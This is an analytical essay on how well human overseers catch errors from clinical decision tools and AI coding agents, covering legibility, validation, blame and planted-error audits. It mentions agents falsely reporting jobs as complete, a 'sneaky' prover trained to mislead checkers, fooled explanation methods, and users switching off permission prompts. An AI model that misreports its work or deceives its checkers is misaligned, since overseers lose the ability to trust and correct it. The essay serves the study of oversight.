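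The most encouraging result also comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment in which some workers could consult an algorithm when deciding which families to investigate. They were free to ignore it but consulted it for at least 73% of decisions. Children in the algorithm group had 29% fewer hospital stays for injuries, although the share of families investigated stayed the same. So people with full discretion can use a tool well enough to improve important outcomes. These workers opened the tool when they had a decision to make, whereas a permission prompt interrupts a programmer who may be thinking about something else.

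### Where the comparison weakens

Some people who supervise agents also approve out of habit, use workarounds and leave text unread, though much of the evidence is self-reported. Agents differ from clinical software in ways that could make human oversight better or worse than the hospital evidence suggests.

| Difference | Clinical software | AI agents | Which way it pushes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
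| How rare errors are | Real dangers are a minority of alerts, but a regular one | Dangerous actions are probably rarer, while faults in finished work are common | Towards less attention to prompts, with little change for finished work |
| How soon errors show | Harm can take days to appear, and treatment can hide it | A failed test shows at once, but a hidden defect doesn't | Towards better oversight of visible errors and worse oversight of hidden ones |
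| How far the tool exceeds its overseer | Clinicians usually know more than a drug rule does | The agent may know more than the person about the code | Towards fewer mistaken refusals, but also fewer errors recognised |
| Volume of output | About 16 reminders per working day in New York | Dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, plus the work itself | Towards worse oversight |
| Whether training rewards looking right | Fixed rules aren't trained to persuade anyone | Some training rewards answers that a judge finds convincing | Towards worse oversight, by an unknown amount |

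If one command in 100 is dangerous and reading each takes ten seconds, a programmer has to read for about 17 minutes per dangerous command. If a better agent cuts the rate to one in 1,000, that rises to nearly three hours, so people will reasonably read less. Suppose they then catch 5% of dangerous commands instead of 17%. Out of 100,000 commands, the number of dangerous ones that get through still falls, from 830 to 95. Oversight can get much worse while the overall result gets better, as long as the remaining errors aren't more serious. Errors seem less rare in finished work, since 41% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues often saw agents report a job as complete when parts were missing or broken.

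Fast feedback is the main reason for optimism. In the Python experiment, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed before they started the next three. They fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, though practice may explain some of the gain. Doctors, by contrast, can rarely find out within the hour which of that day's overrides were mistakes.

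The gap in ability between overseer and agent matters most for how much the overseer's refusal is worth. Doctors override most alerts correctly because they have extra knowledge. Someone supervising a very capable agent has less of this advantage, although they still know best what they want. Dissanayake and colleagues found that beginners fixed 17% of hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no difference. The study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern suggests that overseers need to know the work itself. The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* tended to trust agents in areas they didn't know. One recalled using an unfamiliar library and concluding, "I never used it, so yes you are right!"

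As agents produce more output, each of these problems becomes harder for reviewers to solve just by working harder. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible.

The effect of training is the hardest to estimate. The "sneaky" prover in the prover-verifier experiment became better at misleading people, but its trainers had deliberately rewarded convincing errors. Ordinary training might accidentally have the same effect wherever a judge rewards work that merely looks correct. Tests that check whether the work is correct should counteract this. Nobody has yet shown how much harder it is to spot an agent's mistakes in everyday use after either kind of training.

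People can often undo a software agent's mistakes, which affects how much these clinical findings matter for agents. A nurse can't take back an injection, but a programmer who keeps earlier versions can restore a deleted file in seconds. Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission prompts should show whether an action can be reversed, with stronger warnings for those that can't. That would let people skim most requests and save their attention for the few irreversible ones, such as sending a customer's records to an outside server.

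## Does preferring legible tools strengthen or hollow out human control?

A doctor who chooses the kidney card over the network gives up some accuracy in the hope of gaining control, meaning a real ability to catch and correct the tool's errors. Writers on medical AI and government algorithms disagree about whether legibility provides that control. Some doubt that a person checking outputs one at a time has much control over any tool.

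### Control through understanding

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, defends the "Explanation View", which is that clinicians are justified in using an opaque model's output only if they also get an explanation of why the model produced it. In one of his examples, an opaque AI ranks treatments for a patient with breast cancer and puts removal of both breasts first. The clinician can tell the patient that the AI is very accurate and list the side effects, but can't say why this operation should work better than the alternatives. The patient has to weigh the operation against priorities that aren't in any data, which is hard without knowing the reasons for the ranking. Holm accepts that accuracy alone may justify following an AI in some decisions that clinicians and patients don't make together.

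Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, argue that clinical trials can't prevent a loss of human control by themselves. Trials are slow and expensive, they often enrol patients unlike those in ordinary clinics, and a model can become unreliable when its input data change. An explanation can also expose an error in a single case, for example by showing that the model treated laboratory results as harmless when the clinician finds them worrying. Cinà and colleagues compare AI with an X-ray machine, which only specialists may operate because it can fail in ways that someone has to control. They reject the comparison with drugs that work for unknown reasons.

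The X-ray comparison supports their view less than they suggest. A radiographer mainly needs to know when the machine will produce a bad image, and a hospital can learn much the same about an opaque model by testing it. The laboratory example is stronger, because a clinician can't tell from an error rate on past patients that the model is wrong about this one. But it works only if the explanation accurately reflects how the model works, and Cinà and colleagues concede that explanations can be wrong. Holm notes that clinicians reading a heat map tend to assume the model recognised whatever they would have looked for themselves.

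*“Just” accuracy?* (2022) gives fairness in allocating scarce treatment as a reason for explanations, separate from catching errors. A patient passed over for a kidney, for instance, has little to challenge without a reason. Van der Veer and colleagues found that 13 of the 36 British jurors thought it at least fairly important to explain a kidney decision to the patient. Yet nearly all the jurors preferred the most accurate system, so some people evidently value reasons but don't want to give up accuracy to get them.

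### Control through testing

Holm contrasts his position with the "Validation View", on which clinicians may rely on an opaque model once it has passed the tests required of drugs and medical devices. Its defenders include Alex John London and Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam. London called a blanket preference for simple models a "lethal prejudice". In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), which Holm quotes, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam call for "thorough and rigorous validation" in as many different populations as possible. They think explanations can help developers but shouldn't be used to justify individual outputs.

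On this view, a hospital controls a tool by limiting it to tasks on which it has been shown to work, measuring its errors and switching it off if they rise, and doctors don't need to be able to read it. Epic's first sepsis model fits this view well, since it was a readable kind of model but local testing revealed its weakness.

London also reads the asthma pattern differently from the pneumonia researchers. The model correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, but it would have been a mistake to use it to decide who could go without that care. A hospital that used models only for the decisions they had been validated for would avoid this mistake. But the researchers noticed the problem because they could read a rule. To find the problem by testing alone, they would have had to let the model send patients with asthma home and record how many died.

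Defenders of testing also argue that explanations mostly reassure people. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* summarises an article by Babic and colleagues, who say explanations produce "ersatz understanding", a false impression of understanding the model better. The imaging studies fit this fairly well, since explanations usually raised clinicians' trust but didn't reliably help them reject bad advice.

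### Blame without control

Other writers worry more about what overseers can be blamed for than about what they understand. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) is named after the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish uses the term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it, which protects the technology's reputation.

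One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. The plant's managers had known for weeks about problems with the clogged pipe that set off the accident. Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

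The operators had the power to act, and they made things worse by using it. They didn't know the reactor's true state, so the case also supports the view that control requires understanding. But they needed a gauge to see where the water was, and a clear explanation of how the safety system worked wouldn't have shown them.

Ben Green of the University of Michigan makes a related argument about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He examined 41 policies that require a person to oversee an algorithm and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. The policies therefore create a false sense of security, make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms, and shift responsibility from agencies and vendors to front-line staff. Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate,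 and that the proposed human oversight works, before the public reviews the plan.

Legible tools could make it easier to blame people for errors they had little chance to catch. A nurse who followed bad advice from an opaque model can say that nobody could have seen the fault. But if the hospital bought a readable score, its lawyers can point to a line in it and argue that the nurse should have questioned it, even if the nurse had only 20 seconds to read the score.

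### More control and more errors

A worked example shows how a legible tool can give people more control and still lead to worse care. Suppose one hospital uses a legible tool for 10,000 patients and another uses an opaque tool for 10,000 similar patients. The share of errors that the doctors correct depends on the four steps of control:

share of errors corrected = P(attend) × P(recognise) × P(can act) × P(act correctly)

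Each probability assumes that the doctor got through the steps before it. All the numbers below are invented.

| | Legible tool | Opaque tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors the tool makes | 500 | 200 |
| Doctor attends | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Doctor recognises the error | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Doctor can act | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Doctor acts correctly | 1 | 1 |
| Share of errors corrected | 27% | 5.4% |
| Errors corrected | 135 | 11 |
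| Errors left | 365 | 189 |

Doctors with the legible tool correct about 12 times as many errors, but their patients are left with nearly twice as many uncorrected ones. The example also favors the legible tool by assuming that doctors attend to it twice as often as to the other tool. Clinicians' habits with drug alerts give little reason to expect that.

Even if doctors using the legible tool recognised every error they looked at, they would still miss 230, because they don't look at 40% of the outputs. Legibility helps mainly with recognition, so it can't close the gap here. However, a legible tool that made 259 errors or fewer would match the opaque one. That is a realistic target for data in tables, where the difference in accuracy is often small.

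Rare catastrophic errors, such as fatal doses, are one of several things that could change which tool is better. Suppose each tool makes four catastrophic errors, and doctors catch them at the same rate as that tool's other errors. The legible tool is then better if one catastrophic error is at least as bad as about 205 ordinary ones. But if catastrophic errors are proportional to total errors, so that the legible tool makes ten and the opaque one makes four, the opaque tool is better however much weight catastrophic errors get. A buyer would therefore need to know whether the more accurate tool makes fewer catastrophic errors or only fewer small ones.

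A hidden fault that affects every hospital using a tool could also reverse the result. Each doctor would see only a few of the errors it caused and might take them for bad luck. If both tools learned something like the asthma pattern, and experts found and removed it from the legible one, the opaque tool would do worse than the legible one once the fault added about 186 errors.

The doctors may also overrule outputs that were right. If w is the share of correct outputs that they turn into errors, then:

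errors left = tool's errors × (1 − share corrected) + correct outputs × w

| Change to the example | Errors left with legible tool | Errors left with opaque tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 365 | 189 |
| Opaque tool has a hidden fault that adds 400 errors | 365 | 568 |
| Doctors wrongly overrule 1% of correct legible outputs and 4% of correct opaque ones | 460 | 581 |
| Doctors wrongly overrule 4% of correct legible outputs and 1% of correct opaque ones | 745 | 287 |

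We would expect the third row if doctors distrust tools they can't read. The last row resembles Tapestry, where staff overruled the simple formula more often. In that row, doctors with the opaque tool correct 11 errors and create 98, so their hospital would do better if they never overruled it. A more accurate tool leaves fewer mistakes to correct and more correct outputs to spoil.

### How the preference could weaken control

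If a hospital approves only the kidney card, some of its doctors may paste patients' notes into a chatbot on their own phones because they find it more useful. The hospital's records would list the legible tool, but some decisions would rest on an opaque one that nobody there had tested. People do get round checks that slow them down, as nurses did when they stuck barcodes on carts and programmers did when they switched off permission prompts. But they weren't leaving a legible tool for a more capable one, so we can't estimate from their behaviour how often doctors would. The temptation should grow with the difference in ability between the two tools.

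Developers could also respond to the preference by making tools that merely seem clear. Kirchner and colleagues' "sneaky" prover shows that training can produce such tools. Cinà and colleagues cite studies in which researchers fooled popular explanation methods, including SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. A developer could therefore make a biased model's explanations look innocent. These experiments show the deception is possible, but not that companies practise it or that buyers' preferences would push them towards it.

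Without intending to deceive anyone, a company could pick the explanation users rated highest, even if it made no difference to their decisions. In Nagendran and colleagues' simulation, physicians rated explanations as useful but hardly looked at them more when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, a 2026 editorial, recommends comparing people's performance with and without explanations of the same predictions, and counting how many errors they detect. A developer would find it harder to do well on these measures with explanations that only seem useful.

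There is better evidence that an overseer's approval can stand in for testing, because some laws and policies allow it. The US exemption for clinical decision support spares software from device review partly because a clinician can review the basis for its advice. Van der Veer and colleagues note that a non-binding passage in European data protection law mentions a right to an explanation for decisions "based solely on automated processing". An organisation could try to avoid such rules by having an official approve each decision. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard in US government AI policy.

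These examples show that written rules sometimes accept approval in place of testing. They don't show that these tools do more harm than tested ones, and finding out would take the tests that nobody required. Cinà and colleagues call the choice between explanation and evaluation a false dichotomy. They are right, since a regulator could demand both, but a hospital with money for only one may well choose explanation because it looks like control.

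Reassurance can also reduce later checking. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a language model checked drafts of financial data in which 30% of the entries were wrong. When the researchers told it that only 3% were wrong, it looked up about seven fewer entries per draft. This result comes from one AI reviewer, and people may behave differently.

### When a human reviewer improves the result

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments that measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. To compare different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is roughly:

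g = (average performance together − average performance of the comparison) / standard deviation

Overall, people with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One set of experiments used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

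| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People raised the AI's errors from 27 per 100 to 31 on the hotel reviews, but cut them from 27 to 10 on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which fits the finding that advanced programmers fixed more of an agent's hidden defects than beginners did. This makes it less likely that a weaker overseer can improve a stronger tool's results just by making the final decision.

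The same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), repeated the review for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*. They covered 420 papers, nearly all of them new, and found the same pattern. Human-AI combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Only 54 experiments contributed to the second figure, and it shrank to −0.20 without the outliers. AI agents did most of the review. When the researchers had an AI from another company check samples of the work, it agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the final decisions about which papers to include.

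In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but the researchers report no similar association with outperforming whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. We would expect this if explanations mainly persuade people to follow an AI that is usually right. Having people and the AI do different parts of a task was associated with better results on both comparisons. The researchers call these findings exploratory because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and because experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

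A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if they prevent a rare disaster, which few experiments would include. Where the law or ethics rules out using an AI alone, the relevant comparison is between people using AI and people working without it, and AI usually helps.

### Combining the approaches

A hospital can make a tool's errors easier to catch without making the tool itself legible. Suppose it keeps the opaque tool from the example but adds something quick to check, such as a link to the relevant test result, and doctors then correct 27% of errors instead of 5.4%. That would leave 146 errors, fewer than with either original tool.

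*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a design like this for courts. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit, and a reviewer must confirm that the paperwork meets a list of requirements. With an AI assistant that cited its sources, people's accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, to roughly 94%, and they spent over 25% less time on each requirement. This average gain could come from better advice or better checking, so it doesn't prove that the citations helped reviewers catch the assistant's mistakes.

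As with the penicillin warning, readers can't tell from a citation what the tool missed. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI reviewers. The best found 71, and all of them together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information from the papers. The test didn't include people.

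If the checker is also an AI, it may share the tool's faults. According to *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a scientific paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of human reviewers. Litvak's pooled result suggests that using different systems helps, but pooling reviewers also combines their false alarms, which he didn't measure.

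The order of the checks also matters. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a system for US food benefits in which an AI flagged likely payment errors and staff reviewed the flags. Cases without a flag could still get an ordinary review later, but flagged cases couldn't, so nobody rechecked the ones a reviewer had handled badly. Rechecking a sample of flagged cases would catch some of these mistakes.

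For agents, a plan may be the equivalent of a legible check. Reading a plan might take two minutes, while reviewing 60 commands at ten seconds each would take ten minutes. Claude Code's users rejected plans far more often than permission prompts, but reviewing a plan doesn't catch an agent that later departs from it. Software could compare each action with the approved plan and interrupt the user only for departures, but agents often change course for good reasons, so most interruptions might be false alarms.

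*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends matching the type of oversight to the stakes. People would set objectives and review overall results for most work, monitor some of it for exceptions, and approve individual decisions only above a certain value or where vulnerable people are involved. This makes sense because people quickly tire of approving harmless actions. But it depends on someone classifying the stakes correctly in advance, and monitoring requires a signal that distinguishes bad actions from merely unusual ones.

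None of these designs tells an organisation whether its overseers are paying attention. Planted errors can. Airport security already uses them, with software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags, and Anthropic's planted commands measured the same thing for permission prompts. A hospital could put 50 wrong recommendations into a month's work, with a safeguard to stop them from reaching patients. If doctors caught 20 of the 50, or 40%, and also caught 10 real errors, then:

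estimated real errors = real errors caught / share of planted errors caught = 10 / 0.4 = 25

So doctors probably missed about 15. The estimate is rough, because with only 50 planted errors the true catch rate could plausibly be from 26% to 54%. It also assumes the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Planting obvious errors would make the doctors look more careful than they are, and nobody can plant a kind of error that nobody has thought of. Frequent planted errors may also make doctors more alert, which is good for patients but means the result won't apply once the planting stops.

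Records of what doctors did with each planted error would show where control failed. If they never opened the recommendation, a clearer explanation won't help. If they opened it and accepted it, they may need something easier to check. The hospital should also plant correct recommendations that look odd and count how often doctors overrule them, because a doctor who rejects everything could otherwise get a perfect score.
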